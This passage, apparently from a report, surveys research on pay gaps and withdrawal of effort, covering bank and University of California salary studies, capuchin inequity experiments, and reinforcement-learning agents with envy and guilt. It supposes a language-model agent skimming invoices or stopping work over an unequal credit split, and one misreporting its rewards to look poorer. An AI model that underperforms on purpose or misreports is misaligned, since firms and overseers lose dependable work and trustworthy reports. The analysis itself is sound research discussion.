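People also mind some pay gaps more than others. Cullen and Perez-Truglia (2018), in *How Much Does Your Boss Make?*, studied 2,060 employees of a large commercial bank in Southeast Asia. They asked each employee to guess the average salary of colleagues in the same position and of managers in a higher one. They showed a random selection of employees an average based on real salaries. They tracked everyone's behaviour for 90 days through door swipes, email records and sales figures.

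The random information changed what some employees believed about other people's pay without changing anyone's actual pay. This allowed the researchers to estimate what happens when an employee comes to think that others earn 10 percent more:

| Measure | If colleagues earn 10 percent more | If managers earn 10 percent more |
|---|---|---|
| Hours in the office | 9.4 percent fewer | 1.5 percent more |
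| Emails sent | 4.3 percent fewer | 1.3 percent more |
| Sales | 7.3 percent lower | 1.1 percent higher |

The estimates for colleagues' pay are imprecise. The effect on hours is barely statistically significant, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. The rise in sales linked to managers' pay is small enough to be chance. But on all three measures, the difference between the effects of colleagues' and managers' pay is statistically significant.

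Managers' higher pay bothered employees less than colleagues' higher pay did, even though managers typically earned between 114 and 634 percent more than the employee, while colleagues' average pay was mostly within 16 percent of the employee's own. A simple dislike of earning less than others doesn't explain this. Cullen and Perez-Truglia attribute it to career prospects. Employees who learned that managers earned more also expected higher salaries for themselves in five years. The effect was strongest for jobs a few promotions away, and close to zero for jobs the employee had no realistic chance of getting.

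In contrast, learning that colleagues were paid more made employees less satisfied with their own pay and jobs and less tolerant of inequality. The bank funded the study and employed Cullen at the time, but the results are awkward for an employer because they suggest that workers care most about small pay gaps between people who do the same job.

Dissatisfied employees can withdraw by quitting as well as by working less. *Inequality at Work* (Card, Mas and colleagues, 2011) looked at job satisfaction and plans to leave. In 2008 the *Sacramento Bee* newspaper put the salaries of all California state employees on a searchable website. The researchers told a random selection of employees at three University of California campuses about the site by email, then surveyed all employees there a few days later. The email raised the share who had used the site from 19 percent to almost half. Most of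 the new users looked up people in their own department.

Among the 6,411 employees in the main analysis, those who earned less than the median for their unit and type of job became less satisfied, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The share of them who were very likely to look for a new job rose by 4.3 percentage points, or about a fifth. Employees above the median did not become more satisfied. The effects came mostly from the lowest-paid quarter, and an employee's rank mattered more than the size of the gap.

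The email led only an extra 28 percent of employees to the website, so the effects on those who looked could be up to 3.6 times as large as the average. Workers could also take colleagues' higher pay as a hint that a raise is possible, as the bank's employees apparently did with managers' pay, but the low earners in California did not. Card and colleagues did not measure effort, so we can't tell whether the dissatisfied employees worked less before they left or left instead of working less.

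### Monkeys, cucumbers and grapes

The best-known animal experiment seems to show a simple form of withdrawal. In 2003, Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal reported training capuchin monkeys to hand back a pebble in exchange for food. They tested five females, each beside another monkey. When both monkeys got cucumber, the females accepted it. When the neighbour got a grape, which capuchins prefer, the females rejected the cucumber about one time in three, and some threw it back at the experimenter. About one time in six, they did not return the pebble. When the neighbour got a grape without doing anything for it, roughly three quarters of the exchanges failed.

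Fehr and Schmidt's formula can't explain why a monkey refuses cucumber when its neighbour gets a grape. Refusing widens the gap, because the monkey ends up with less food and the neighbour keeps the grape. An inequity-averse monkey would therefore eat the cucumber, however strong its envy. Many people take the refusal as evidence that monkeys share the human dislike of unequal pay, but it makes more sense as a response to the experimenter, who might offer something better next time.

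The refusals may also have little to do with the neighbour. Experimenters have known since the 1920s that animals expecting good food often refuse worse food, even when alone. Brosnan and de Waal tested for this by placing grapes in front of the spot where the other monkey would have been. The females again refused cucumber more often than when both monkeys got it.

In that test, however, refusals became less common over 25 exchanges, whereas they became more common when another monkey was getting the grapes. Brosnan and de Waal took this as a sign that the neighbour mattered. Critics questioned how much could be concluded from the last ten exchanges. Later researchers controlled for expectations in other ways, for instance by showing the better food and then hiding it.

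In 2017, Jan Engelmann and colleagues tested a related explanation, that chimpanzees refuse food because they are disappointed in a person who could have given them something better. Either a person or a machine handed out the food, with or without another chimpanzee present. The chimpanzees refused food more often when it came from a person, but the presence of a partner made no difference. Gächter and Thöni's workers behaved in a loosely similar way, cutting their effort when an employer chose the unequal wages but not when a random device did.

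Dozens of later experiments have produced mixed results. Researchers have reported refusals over unequal food in dogs, crows, rats and several kinds of monkey, but failed to find them in orangutans, squirrel monkeys and others. Results differ even between studies of the same species, and the samples are often tiny. In a 2024 meta-analysis of such experiments, Oded Ritov and colleagues found no evidence of inequity aversion in non-human animals. Their result weakens the claim that withdrawal over unequal rewards is an old and general product of evolution, which any intelligent agent might be expected to share, though it doesn't prove that no animal minds unequal treatment.

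### What could carry over to machines

Some reasons for withdrawing effort don't depend on human feelings. If an agent reliably does less when it gets less, anyone who relies on its work has a reason not to underpay it. If it matches its partners' contributions, they can't exploit it for long. A program can follow either rule as long as it has a record of what others did or received.

However, doing less for less pay deters underpayment only if the other party connects the drop in effort to the pay gap. Cohn and colleagues could make this connection because they had a control group. A firm that sees only more errors in A's invoices could easily blame the model or the instructions.

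Work tires people, so a worker who skims saves effort even if nobody else loses by it. A language-model agent does not tire by its five-hundredth invoice, and the firm pays for the computing. In the invoice job with a shared pot, A stops if its alpha, which measures how much it dislikes the gap, exceeds 0.4, assuming that the effort of working lowers each agent's payoff by 1. If working takes no effort, the threshold rises to 0.75.

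Concerns about status and livelihood don't automatically apply to A either. The university employees could look for better jobs, and the bank employees could hope for promotion. For many workers, pay also determines where they live and how others see them. A has no living expenses and no career at the firm. Its 30 percent share of the credit may not affect it at all, unless the firm uses credit to decide, for example, which agent gets the next task or the larger computing budget.

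Human averages are also a poor guide to AI agents because people vary more than copies of one model do. Gächter and Thöni's workers reacted in opposite ways, which kept the average change small. If a firm runs 100 copies of the same model with the same instructions, and one responds to an unequal split by skimming invoices, most of the others may do the same.

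## Simulations with identical agents: when aversion to inequality helps

With artificial agents, a researcher can set alpha and beta and observe how a whole group behaves. Hughes and colleagues did this in 2018 with groups of five learning agents, and much of the later work on inequity-averse agents builds on their method. All five agents had the same abilities and earned one point per apple, so gaps in reward came from what the agents did and where they happened to be, not from anyone's decision to favour one of them.

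The agents played Cleanup, where somebody has to clear waste for no reward, and Harvest, where they have to leave enough apples unpicked. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and each agent sees only the 15-by-15 square of cells around it. In both games, an agent that hits another with the fining beam loses 1 point and the target loses 50, while an agent that misses loses nothing.

To check that both games are social dilemmas, the researchers built versions in which some agents could not clean, or could not pick apples in sparse areas, and compared what cooperators and free-riders earned. Ordinary agents, which learn only from their own points, failed to cooperate in either game.

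### Comparing rewards over time

Fehr and Schmidt's formula compares final payoffs, but agents in a video game earn points at different moments. If one agent eats an apple at step 10 and another at step 11, a step-by-step comparison makes the first agent guilty and then envious, although the two are doing equally well. Hughes and colleagues therefore gave each agent a trace, a running record of its rewards in which old rewards fade:

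trace now = d × trace one step earlier + reward now

The decay factor d lies between 0 and 1. If d is 0.9, an apple adds 1 to the trace when the agent eats it and still counts for about 0.35 ten steps later. Training then pushes each agent to raise a modified reward:

modified reward = reward now − α × (average shortfall) − β × (average lead)

The shortfall and the lead are gaps between the agent's trace and the others' traces, averaged over the others as in Fehr and Schmidt's formula. As before, α is the weight on envy and β the weight on guilt. The original paper's equation has a wrong index in the guilt term, and its appendix swaps α and β. The form above is corrected, and *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* also uses it.

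Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with an α of 5 and a β of 0.05. Even this small β matters because the deduction recurs at every step until the trace fades. Suppose d is 0.9 and an agent that is ahead of everyone eats one more apple. It loses 0.05 at once, 0.045 at the next step, and about 0.5 in total if it stays ahead, so the apple is worth only half a point. At a β of 0.1 the apple would be worth nothing, and above that the agent would do better not to eat.

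### Guilt in Cleanup

In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents earned far more than ordinary agents did, and they didn't rely on fines to do so. Two agents in each group consistently cleaned up large amounts of waste.

Hughes and colleagues' explanation is that an agent that is ahead in Cleanup can quickly reduce its guilt by cleaning, because more apples then grow for the others to eat and its lead shrinks. In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly, even when all five agents had it. Restraint there means not picking apples, and whether an agent is ahead at a given moment depends on where the remaining apples happen to be, so guilt is a poor guide to when it should stop picking.

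Guilt also works only if enough of the group already cooperates, as a short calculation for large groups in the appendix shows. Suppose that in the short run a free-rider earns 3 and a cooperator earns 1. If a share x of the group cooperates, the average is 3 − 2x, so a free-rider is 2x ahead of it. Guilt subtracts β times that lead from the free-rider's payoff, and cooperating becomes the better choice once β × x exceeds 1. With a β of 2, more than half the group must already be cooperating. Fehr and Schmidt's model doesn't allow a β that high for people, but a designer can choose it for an agent. When β applies to a trace instead of once to a payoff, it can be much smaller because the deduction recurs.

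A selfish agent in such a group is not under this pressure and can stay in the apple field while the guilty agents clean. Hughes and colleagues concede that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable", and that they must make up a large part of the group for cooperation to last.

### Envy and the fining beam

Envy, unlike guilt, did not improve results in Cleanup. In Harvest it improved them much more than guilt did, and one envious agent among five was enough to produce the improvement. That agent fined those that picked too much, and they learned to pick less.

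An envious agent fires the beam because it loses less by firing than by staying behind. For example, an agent with an α of 5 and no guilt might have a trace 10 below that of one other agent and level with the rest. Its average shortfall is then 2.5, so it loses 12.5 points at every step. Hitting the other agent with the beam takes 1 point from the envious agent and 50 from its target, which wipes out the shortfall immediately. Picking fewer apples would widen the shortfall, because each agent keeps what it picks.

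So the envious agents in Harvest helped by punishing over-harvesters, not by working less. Envy over the invoice credit could make A stop working because A and B share a pot, so A's idleness also costs B money. In Harvest, an idle agent just leaves more apples for the others. The same formula can therefore lead to fines in one setting and withdrawal in another, depending on which action hurts the better-off party. The Harvest result is evidence that punishment can protect a shared resource, but it doesn't support withdrawal.

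Cleanup is closer to a test of withdrawal, because if a cleaner stops, the others eventually run out of apples. An envious cleaner can catch up with the others by joining them in the field or by fining them. Hughes and colleagues explain that envy did not create cooperation in Cleanup because fines may drive an agent away from the apples but do not make cleaning more attractive. However, ordinary agents also cleaned too little to sustain the group, so the experiment can't show how much damage envy would do to a group that was already cooperating.

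The study also included a smaller game that isolates the motive. Two agents sit in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other, and the poorer agent can press a button that removes whatever apples the richer one has not yet eaten. The poorer agent gains nothing by pressing it. Envious agents pressed the button, and selfish agents did not. In two companion games, guilty agents used a button to give apples to the other player, even when the apples came from their own supply.

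In Harvest, the groups with envious agents picked many more apples than the ordinary groups, but they lost a large part of the gain to fines. Every successful hit destroys 51 points, as much as the group earns from 51 apples. Hughes and colleagues call this cooperation "grossly inefficient" and compare it to experiments in which people pay to punish one another.

The fines also fell on suitable targets partly because the agents were identical. When all agents have the same abilities and get the same reward per apple, one that is well ahead has probably picked a lot of apples, which is often harmful in Harvest.

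### Why the timing matters

Both aversions work partly by giving an agent early feedback. The harm from over-harvesting comes long after the agent eats the extra apples, and a learning algorithm has trouble linking an action to a consequence hundreds of steps later. Guilt makes the extra apples less rewarding as soon as the agent eats them. Envy makes another agent fire at the over-harvester, which then suffers a loss soon after the act.

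Hughes and colleagues tested this explanation by delaying the guilt or envy signal. The delay removed the benefit of guilt in Cleanup and of envy in Harvest. A late envy signal still leads an agent to fine another, but the fined agent may by then be doing something harmless, so it learns nothing useful from the fine.

The appendix also argues that the fines fall mainly on free-riders because an agent can often avoid the one that fines by behaving cooperatively, and because agents that fine others have reason not to fine each other, since the other might retaliate. But this only starts if agents learn to free-ride first, as they do in Harvest. In Cleanup, the water starts out too dirty for apples to grow, so some agents learn to clean before there is much to free-ride on.

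### Later tests of the same agents

Other researchers have since used these agents for comparison, with mixed results. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) credits guilt as one of the first methods to produce cooperation in Cleanup. But in the four-agent Cleanup experiments in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025), inequity-averse agents failed to learn effectively. The paper's explanation is that they still depend too heavily on their individual rewards.

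*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* retested inequity aversion with a newer learning algorithm and agents that could see the whole map. In Cleanup with five agents, inequity-averse groups earned an average of 964 points per episode, compared with 248 for selfish groups, and the poorest agent earned 96 instead of 5. With seven agents, inequity-averse groups earned only slightly more than selfish ones, 345 points compared with 313.

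The researchers chose α and β by trying many combinations. In Cleanup with three or seven agents, the combination they selected had an α of zero, so the agents tuned for good group results had guilt but no envy. The researchers also found that a strong β made agents stop eating altogether. This is to be expected from how the trace is calculated, because an agent that has just eaten looks far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though apples are about to grow for the cleaner.

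In Harvest, groups of seven inequity-averse agents averaged −1,935 points, compared with 211 for selfish groups. The inequity-averse agents either almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another, and only the beam can push a total so far below zero. The eight runs varied so much that the average means little (the 95 percent interval runs from about −6,500 to 2,600). Still, the outcome is a reason for caution about the 2018 result. One envious agent can police the others, but when every agent is envious, each has a reason to fire at whoever is ahead. That might explain the difference between the two studies, although they also differ in group size and learning algorithm.

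### Aiming for a particular division

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the two weights with a single target. They borrowed the idea of social value orientation from psychology, where it describes how a person likes to see rewards divided between themselves and others. The agent calculates a reward angle:

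reward angle = arctangent of (average reward of the others ÷ own reward)

The angle is 0 degrees if the agent gets everything, 45 degrees if it gets as much as the others do on average, and 90 degrees if the others get everything. Each agent has a target angle, and its modified reward is:

modified reward = own reward − w × (distance between the target angle and the actual angle)

The weight w sets how strongly the agent cares about its target. In the invoice job, A nets 5 and B nets 13 if both work, which puts A at 69 degrees. If A stops, they net 3 and 6, which puts A at 63 degrees. If A's target is 45 degrees, stopping would bring it closer, and A would stop if w were large enough. With a target of 90 degrees, A would keep working, because stopping would take it further from the target.

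McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup or a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. Populations in which every agent had a target angle of 45 degrees, meaning equal rewards for itself and others, earned about 1 point per episode in Cleanup, hardly more than selfish agents. The angle ignores the size of the rewards, so agents that all earn almost nothing are as close to the target as agents that all earn a lot, and the target gives them no reason to produce anything.

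Populations in which every agent had a target of 90 degrees did much better in Cleanup, earning 564 points. But nearly all the agents were trying to help the others, so most of the reward went to the few that ate the apples. The best Cleanup results came from mixed populations with an average target of 75 degrees, which earned 1,939 points, shared far more equally. In one such population, the agents with higher targets cleaned more and tended to leave for the river while they could still see apples to pick.

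Social value orientation has since become a standard method in the field. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a software library of nine social dilemmas, includes it alongside a few general learning algorithms and a method by which agents exchange part of their rewards. The library does not implement inequity aversion.

### Fairness without envy

An agent can value a fair division without ever gaining from another's loss. The reward in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* combines altruism and fairness in this way. For two agents it is:

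modified reward = (s × own^ρ + (1 − s) × other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight s sets how selfish the agent is, and ρ (rho) sets how much it cares about balance. When ρ is 1, the formula is a plain weighted sum. When ρ is lower, an uneven split is worth less. For example, if s and ρ are both 0.5, rewards of 10 and 10 are worth 10 to the agent, but rewards of 2 and 18 are worth only 8, although the total is the same.

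For positive rewards and any s between 0 and 1, the result goes up whenever either agent gets more. An agent with this reward would keep working in A's position, because stopping lowers both its own payoff and B's. It would also have no reason to fine an agent just for being ahead. The researchers indeed report that their agents tend not to punish free-riders. They count this as a limitation, since punishment helps sustain cooperation among people.

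They applied the formula to the rewards that agents go on to earn, whereas Hughes and colleagues' trace covers only past rewards. They then compared their agents with three other kinds, in groups of two. In the harder of their two versions of Cleanup, the cleaning beam failed half the time.

| What the agents learn from | Cleanup runs in which both agents cleaned | Group reward per step in Cleanup | Group reward per step in Harvest |
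|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 9 of 10 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| The group's average reward | 0 of 10 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Own reward only | 0 of 10 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Own reward with inequity aversion | 2 of 10 | 0.14 | 0.43 |

In Cleanup, inequity-averse agents divided the apples fairly evenly, but mostly because the free-rider left some for the cleaner, not because the two cleaned more. Together they did a little over half as much cleaning as the agents with altruism and fairness. In Harvest, they earned less than selfish agents and had picked almost everything by the end of the episode. Their advantage in Cleanup was smaller when the cleaning beam always worked, with both agents cleaning in 6 of 10 runs against 3.

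This is a small test. With only two agents, no agent can free-ride on a group of cleaners, and the Harvest comparison used a single random seed (one set of random starting conditions). Most of the effect seems to come from altruism. When the researchers varied ρ in Cleanup, the agents shared rewards and cleaning more evenly but did not clean more overall. In Harvest, only an extreme value of ρ made a visible difference.

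Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, get a similar effect with logarithms. Their agent adds the logarithm of its own expected reward to k times the sum of the logarithms of the others' expected rewards. Because the logarithm rises steeply near zero, an extra apple counts most when it goes to an agent that has few.

The logarithm also lowers the amount of altruism that cooperation requires. Suppose two agents get 3 each if both cooperate, but if one exploits the other, the exploiter gets 5 and the cooperator gets 1. With plain payoffs, cooperating is at least as good as exploiting when 3 + 3k is at least 5 + k. This requires k to be at least 1, which means the agent must care about the other at least as much as about itself. With logarithms, k only has to be about 0.46, because the other's fall from 3 to 1 is proportionally larger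 than the agent's own gain from 3 to 5.

In Cleanup with seven agents and short episodes of 100 steps, groups that maximised the sum of the logarithms of rewards picked about 120 apples, and all seven agents got a similar number. Groups that maximised the plain sum of rewards picked about 40, because only two agents learned to harvest. Among the values of k that Xu and colleagues tried with logarithms, 0.7 worked best and 1 worst. The experiment supports concern for the worst-off over concern for the total, but it does not show whether either works better than envy or guilt, because it did not include inequity-averse agents.

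### What the designer has to supply

None of these agents learns how much weight to give fairness. Hughes and colleagues note that, besides α and β, someone has to choose the right mix of selfish and inequity-averse agents, especially in games with unequal outcomes. The agents with altruism and fairness needed a ρ of 0.2 in Cleanup and 0.6 in Harvest. A firm that assigned them to a new task would have to search for ρ again, and might not discover a bad choice until the work was under way.

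The 2018 agents also need to see everyone's trace, which is rarely possible outside a simulation. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, each agent instead learns to predict its own reward and then estimates what it would have earned in another agent's place. It also counts the rewards it expects the other agent to get soon, so that an agent that is cleaning doesn't look poorer than it is. With five agents in Cleanup, these inequity-averse agents earned 1,353 points, compared with 964 when they had access to the true rewards. The poorest agent earned 251 instead of 96, and all five did a similar share of the cleaning. But counting expected rewards backfires when agents see only part of the map.

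Agents can also compare reputations and levels of cooperation instead of rewards. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, an agent mainly dislikes having a worse reputation than its peers, and to a lesser degree dislikes cooperating much more than they do. If cleaning earns reputation, the first dislike gives an agent that has fallen behind a reason to clean more. The second could still lead it to stop cleaning, but only when the others contribute too little, as with human conditional cooperators.

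## Simulations with unequal agents: when low earners stop working

When an apple is worth one point to whoever eats it, an agent that is far ahead has usually eaten more than the others. Demir and colleagues changed two standard games so that some agents earn more than others for the same behaviour, then trained inequity-averse agents in them. In one game, the agents that earned less stopped moving altogether. Their study is the most direct simulated test of whether a dislike of inequality leads to withdrawal.

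### Unequal versions of two games

In Coins, a red agent and a blue agent collect coins of both colours. Any coin gives its collector 1 point, but taking a coin of the other agent's colour costs that agent 2 points. Agents cooperate by taking only coins of their own colour. If both agents take whatever they can reach, each gains 1 point per coin but loses 2 points on half of the coins the other takes, so both average zero.

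The second game is a version of Harvest with ten agents. Its beam doesn't fine the target but removes it from the game for 25 steps. Demir and colleagues made two unequal versions of each game:

| Game | Some agents | The others |
|---|---|---|
| Coins, unequal rewards | Get 0.5 per coin and lose 1 when the other takes their coin | Get 1.5 per coin and lose 3 when the other takes their coin |
| Harvest, unequal rewards | Get 0.5 per apple | Get 1.5 per apple |
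| Coins, biased spawning | Standard | After taking the other's coin, see only coins of their own colour appear for 25 steps |
| Harvest, unequal beams | Standard | Have a wider beam |

These are asymmetric social dilemmas. Every agent does better by defecting, but their payoffs differ for at least one of four outcomes: mutual cooperation, exploiting a cooperator, being exploited, and mutual defection.

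The same agent need not be ahead in all four outcomes. In a prisoner's dilemma that Gary Charness and colleagues published in 2007, the first player gets 10 and the second gets 13 if both cooperate, and they get 7 and 6 if both defect. With Fehr and Schmidt's formula, the first player's utility is 10 − 3α if both cooperate and 7 − β if both defect. If α is greater than 1 + β/3, the first player prefers mutual defection, although it lowers the total payoff from 23 to 13.

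People also tend to cooperate less in asymmetric dilemmas. In several experiments that Demir and colleagues review, the disadvantaged players defected more often, but in another the high earners cooperated less.

### Low earners that stand still

Selfish agents in the unequal version of Harvest depleted the apples and fired at one another, and the low earners fired more. Demir and colleagues then gave all ten agents standard inequity aversion, with an α (envy) of 3 and a β (guilt) of 0.05. The low earners stopped moving, and the high earners took the remaining apples. With the same settings, inequity-averse agents had outperformed selfish ones when all ten earned the same per apple. In these simulations, then, agents stopped only when envy was combined with unequal rewards.

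The low earners gained nothing by stopping and left more apples for the high earners, who kept collecting until late in the episode. Anyone who checked only whether the apples lasted would have thought the group was doing well.

Stopping doesn't improve a low earner's score under the formula either. An apple raises the agent's trace, its running record of rewards, by 0.5, which narrows the gap with each of the five high earners. The trace fades by about 11 percent per step, so if the agent stays behind, one apple reduces its total envy penalties by about 7 points, on top of the half point it earns. Envy should therefore make an apple about 15 times as valuable to a low earner.

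The learning process is the more likely cause. If each high earner is 2 points ahead, a low earner loses 3.3 points at every step, whatever it does. The size of that loss depends mostly on what the high earners eat, so the effect of a single apple is hard to detect. An algorithm that rates every action as about equally bad can easily settle on standing still. Demir and colleagues attribute the standstill to the heavy punishment for falling behind, which fits this explanation, though they didn't test it separately. If this explanation is right, the low earners stopped working because their reward signal had become too noisy for them to learn to work, not because they were trying to put pressure on anyone.

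The low earners behaved differently under social value orientation with a target of 45 degrees, which means equal rewards. Low and high earners fired their beams about equally often, but the high earners spent more time out of the game. Demir and colleagues conclude that the low earners were targeting the high earners.

Some arithmetic shows why this helps. If all ten agents pick apples at the same rate, a high earner's trace is three times a low earner's. The low earner's reward angle is then about 65 degrees and the high earner's about 32, so both miss the target despite behaving identically. A high earner that spends 25 steps out of the game loses about 94 percent of its trace, which moves the low earner's angle from 65 to about 61 degrees without the low earner picking any apples.

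The standstill did not occur in every unequal game. In Harvest with unequal beams, inequity-averse agents earned more than selfish ones and fought less, although the differences between the two kinds of agent grew. In Coins with unequal rewards, inequity aversion produced some cooperation but worked less well for the better-paid agent.

### How raw rewards mislead

If one agent earns 0.5 per apple and another earns 1.5, their rewards differ by one point after each picks a single apple. Comparing raw rewards therefore makes a restrained high earner look like an over-harvester. It can also hide real over-harvesting, since a low earner can pick three apples for every one that a high earner picks and end up with the same reward.

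Demir and colleagues illustrate the problem with two prisoners, the second of whom has an earlier conviction that adds five years to every possible sentence. They rescale each prisoner's outcomes so that the worst possible sentence counts as 0 and the best as 1:

scaled outcome = (outcome − own worst) ÷ (own best − own worst)

| Choices | Years for first and second prisoner | Scaled outcomes |
|---|---|---|
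| Both cooperate | 1 and 6 | 0.67 and 0.67 |
| Only the first defects | 0 and 8 | 1 and 0 |
| Only the second defects | 3 and 5 | 0 and 1 |
| Both defect | 2 and 7 | 0.33 and 0.33 |

For example, the second prisoner's sentences range from 5 to 8 years, so 6 years is two thirds of the way from worst to best. After scaling, the two positions are identical.

Without scaling, envy encourages the second prisoner to defect. If both are cooperating, defecting saves the second prisoner a year and shrinks the gap from 5 years to 2, a gain of 1 + 3α. Even after betraying someone who cooperated, the second prisoner still looks like the victim, serving 5 years to the other's 3. With scaling, mutual cooperation leaves no gap, so whoever defects moves ahead by 1 and feels guilt of β.

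Scaling doesn't remove the temptation to defect, because it applies only to the comparison between agents. Defecting still saves either prisoner an actual year and is worth 1 − β to them. Cooperation therefore requires a β of at least 1, and the designer still has to decide how strongly each agent should care about fairness.

### Three repairs and their results

Demir and colleagues measure where an agent's trace falls between the lowest and highest values it has reached so far, because agents in the games are not told their best and worst possible outcomes.

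The second repair multiplies each agent's α and β by a number specific to that agent. The idea is that agents whose actions have larger effects should care more about the group. In Harvest with unequal rewards, the multiplier was 4 for low earners and 6 for high earners.

The third repair removes the need to see everyone's rewards. An agent sees only the 11-by-11 square of cells around it and learns the scaled traces of the agents there. For an agent out of view, it uses the most recent estimate held by any agent it can see. This works only if agents pass on true values. A language-model agent that could misreport its rewards might make itself look poorer than it was.

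With all three repairs, both agents in the unequal-reward version of Coins learned to take only their own coins. In Harvest, the low earners with inequity aversion stayed active, and all the agents fired their beams less. Under social value orientation, the high earners no longer spent more time out of the game than the low earners. The repairs also made the two kinds of agent behave more alike when their beams differed.

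Demir and colleagues tested the repairs only together, so it isn't clear which of them got the low earners working again. Scaling could plausibly have done so, because it caps every gap at 1 and so limits how far the penalty can outweigh the reward for an apple. But a lower α might have had the same effect. The repaired agents also had multipliers chosen for each kind of agent, whereas the standard agents had the same weights whatever they earned.

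The researchers set the multipliers by hand and did not always follow their own rule. In Coins with biased spawning, taking the other agent's coin has a larger effect when the biased agent does it, yet that agent's multiplier was 8, compared with 13.5 for the standard agent. The biased agent's apparent advantage was also a handicap among selfish agents, because after it took the other's coin, only coins of its own colour appeared, and the standard agent collected most of them. A designer who wants to hold advantaged agents to a higher standard must first work out which agents are advantaged, which can depend on how the others play.

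### When the gap itself is unfair

Neither prisoner's choice affects the five extra years, so it makes sense to ignore them when judging who cooperated. But scaling ignores any lasting gap, whether or not the gap is justified.

In the invoice job with a 30/70 split, A's possible payoffs range from 0 to 5 and B's from 0 to 13. If both work, A gets 5 and B gets 13, so both have a scaled outcome of 1 and A has nothing to envy. If A stops, its scaled outcome falls to 0.6 and B's to 0.46. A therefore keeps working however large its α is, and the same is true at a 20/80 split. Scaling prevents withdrawal by leaving the firm's unexplained decision to split the pay unequally out of A's fairness comparison.

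Estimating the range from experience adds another problem, because the longer an agent is excluded, the more normal its exclusion looks. Suppose other agents have always kept one agent away from the apples, so its trace has never risen above 1. When the trace reaches 1 again, the agent's scaled outcome is as high as that of an agent at its own peak of 10. People who accept pay gaps that they can see a reason for have checked the reason, but scaling by past range involves no such check.

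*Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* takes the opposite view of what fairness requires. In its version of Coins, 15 of every 16 coins are green. The group's total is highest when each agent takes only its own coins, but the green agent then gets nearly everything. Scaling would treat this split as fair if both agents were doing as well as they could. The paper would instead have the green agent leave some of its coins to the red one, even though this lowers the total.

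The paper's method adjusts the direction of learning and leaves the reward unchanged. During training, each agent works out which changes would raise its own return and which would raise the group's average. If the two conflict, an agent below the average gives priority to its own return, but only through changes that don't reduce the group's. An agent above the average does the reverse.

This method made the two agents' returns in Coins almost equal. The Gini coefficient is 0 when all agents earn the same and approaches 1 when one agent earns everything. It was 0.01 with this method, compared with 0.12 for inequity-averse agents. In a Harvest game where two of the four agents started near the apples, inequity aversion produced the lowest Gini coefficient of all the methods, 0.087. But the inequity-averse agents earned little, so a low Gini coefficient can also mean that all the agents earned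 similarly little.

A designer choosing whether to scale such a gap away or close it must decide whether agents should have to live with bad luck. People disagree about this too, and training data from a game can't settle it.

### Dividing a shared resource

Other researchers put fairness into the group's goal or into the rule for dividing resources. In *Beyond Scalar Welfare*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) draw on theories of distributive justice, which are about how a society should share benefits and burdens. They require agents with equal entitlement to end up with outcomes within a tolerance band around the average. They measure how far each agent falls outside the band, then calculate how much of this excess would have to move between agents for all of them to be equally far outside it. During training, a penalty grows when this amount exceeds a set limit and shrinks when it doesn't.

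In one test, four agents shared a server. With a standard learning method, the server was busy 98 percent of the time, but the best-served agent had a utility of 0.83 and the worst-served had 0.00. With the constraint added, these utilities were closer, at 0.61 and 0.03, but still far from equal, and the server was busy 95 percent of the time.

The measure can also miss inequality between A and B. Suppose they get 30 and 70 and the band runs from 45 to 55. A is 15 below the band and B is 15 above it. The measure depends only on how evenly the excess is spread, so it is zero and the penalty never starts. The same happens when five agents earn 0.5 per apple, five earn 1.5 and all pick the same number. For some applications, Nguyen and colleagues suggest splitting the measure into parts above and below the average, which would detect the inequality in both cases.

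*α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026) gives all agents one shared goal, in which a gain counts for more when it goes to an agent that expects to earn less. The α here is a fairness setting, unrelated to envy. When α is 1, a gain for an agent that expects 10 points counts about three times as much as the same gain for one that expects 30. A low earner therefore has more reason to work, because its apples count the most.

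They criticise both standard inequity aversion and Demir and colleagues' corrected version for making rewards depend on history. The same move in the same situation can earn different amounts depending on who ate what earlier, which undermines the theory behind many learning algorithms. They prove that no update in an idealised version of their own method worsens performance on the shared goal.

In Harvest, their agents did slightly better than agents that maximised the total, and shared the apples more equally. In Cleanup, the gain in apples was minimal, and the earlier logarithm-based method from *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* seemed to work better. Training became unstable at settings above 1 because almost all the weight then fell on the agents that were learning worst. The method also assumes that everyone accepts a common goal, which is unlikely if the agents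 work for different firms.

Another option is to change the allocation rule rather than the agents. *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (2025) keeps a running total of what each agent has received and uses it in later allocation decisions. Old disadvantages remain in this total, unlike in the trace used for inequity aversion, which fades over time.

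Oin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, compared allocation rules in a simulated network. Each member can contribute to pools it shares with its neighbours. The pools grow, and a rule divides the proceeds. Members' strategies evolve according to local payoffs, and a member with too few resources cannot contribute. Oin, Zou and Wang call this a poverty trap. A low earner in this model may stop contributing because it lacks resources, even if it has no aversion to inequality.

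Equal division drove cooperation to almost zero, since members who contributed nothing received as much from each pool as those who contributed. Division in proportion to contributions kept about half the members cooperating, but the Gini coefficient was about 0.65. An artificial planner that learned how to divide each pool raised cooperation to nearly 100 percent, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3. The researchers simplified its policy into a rule based on how many neighbours a member has. The rule protects members with few neighbours from the poverty trap, rewards contributions by those with a moderate number, and keeps the best-connected from accumulating too much.

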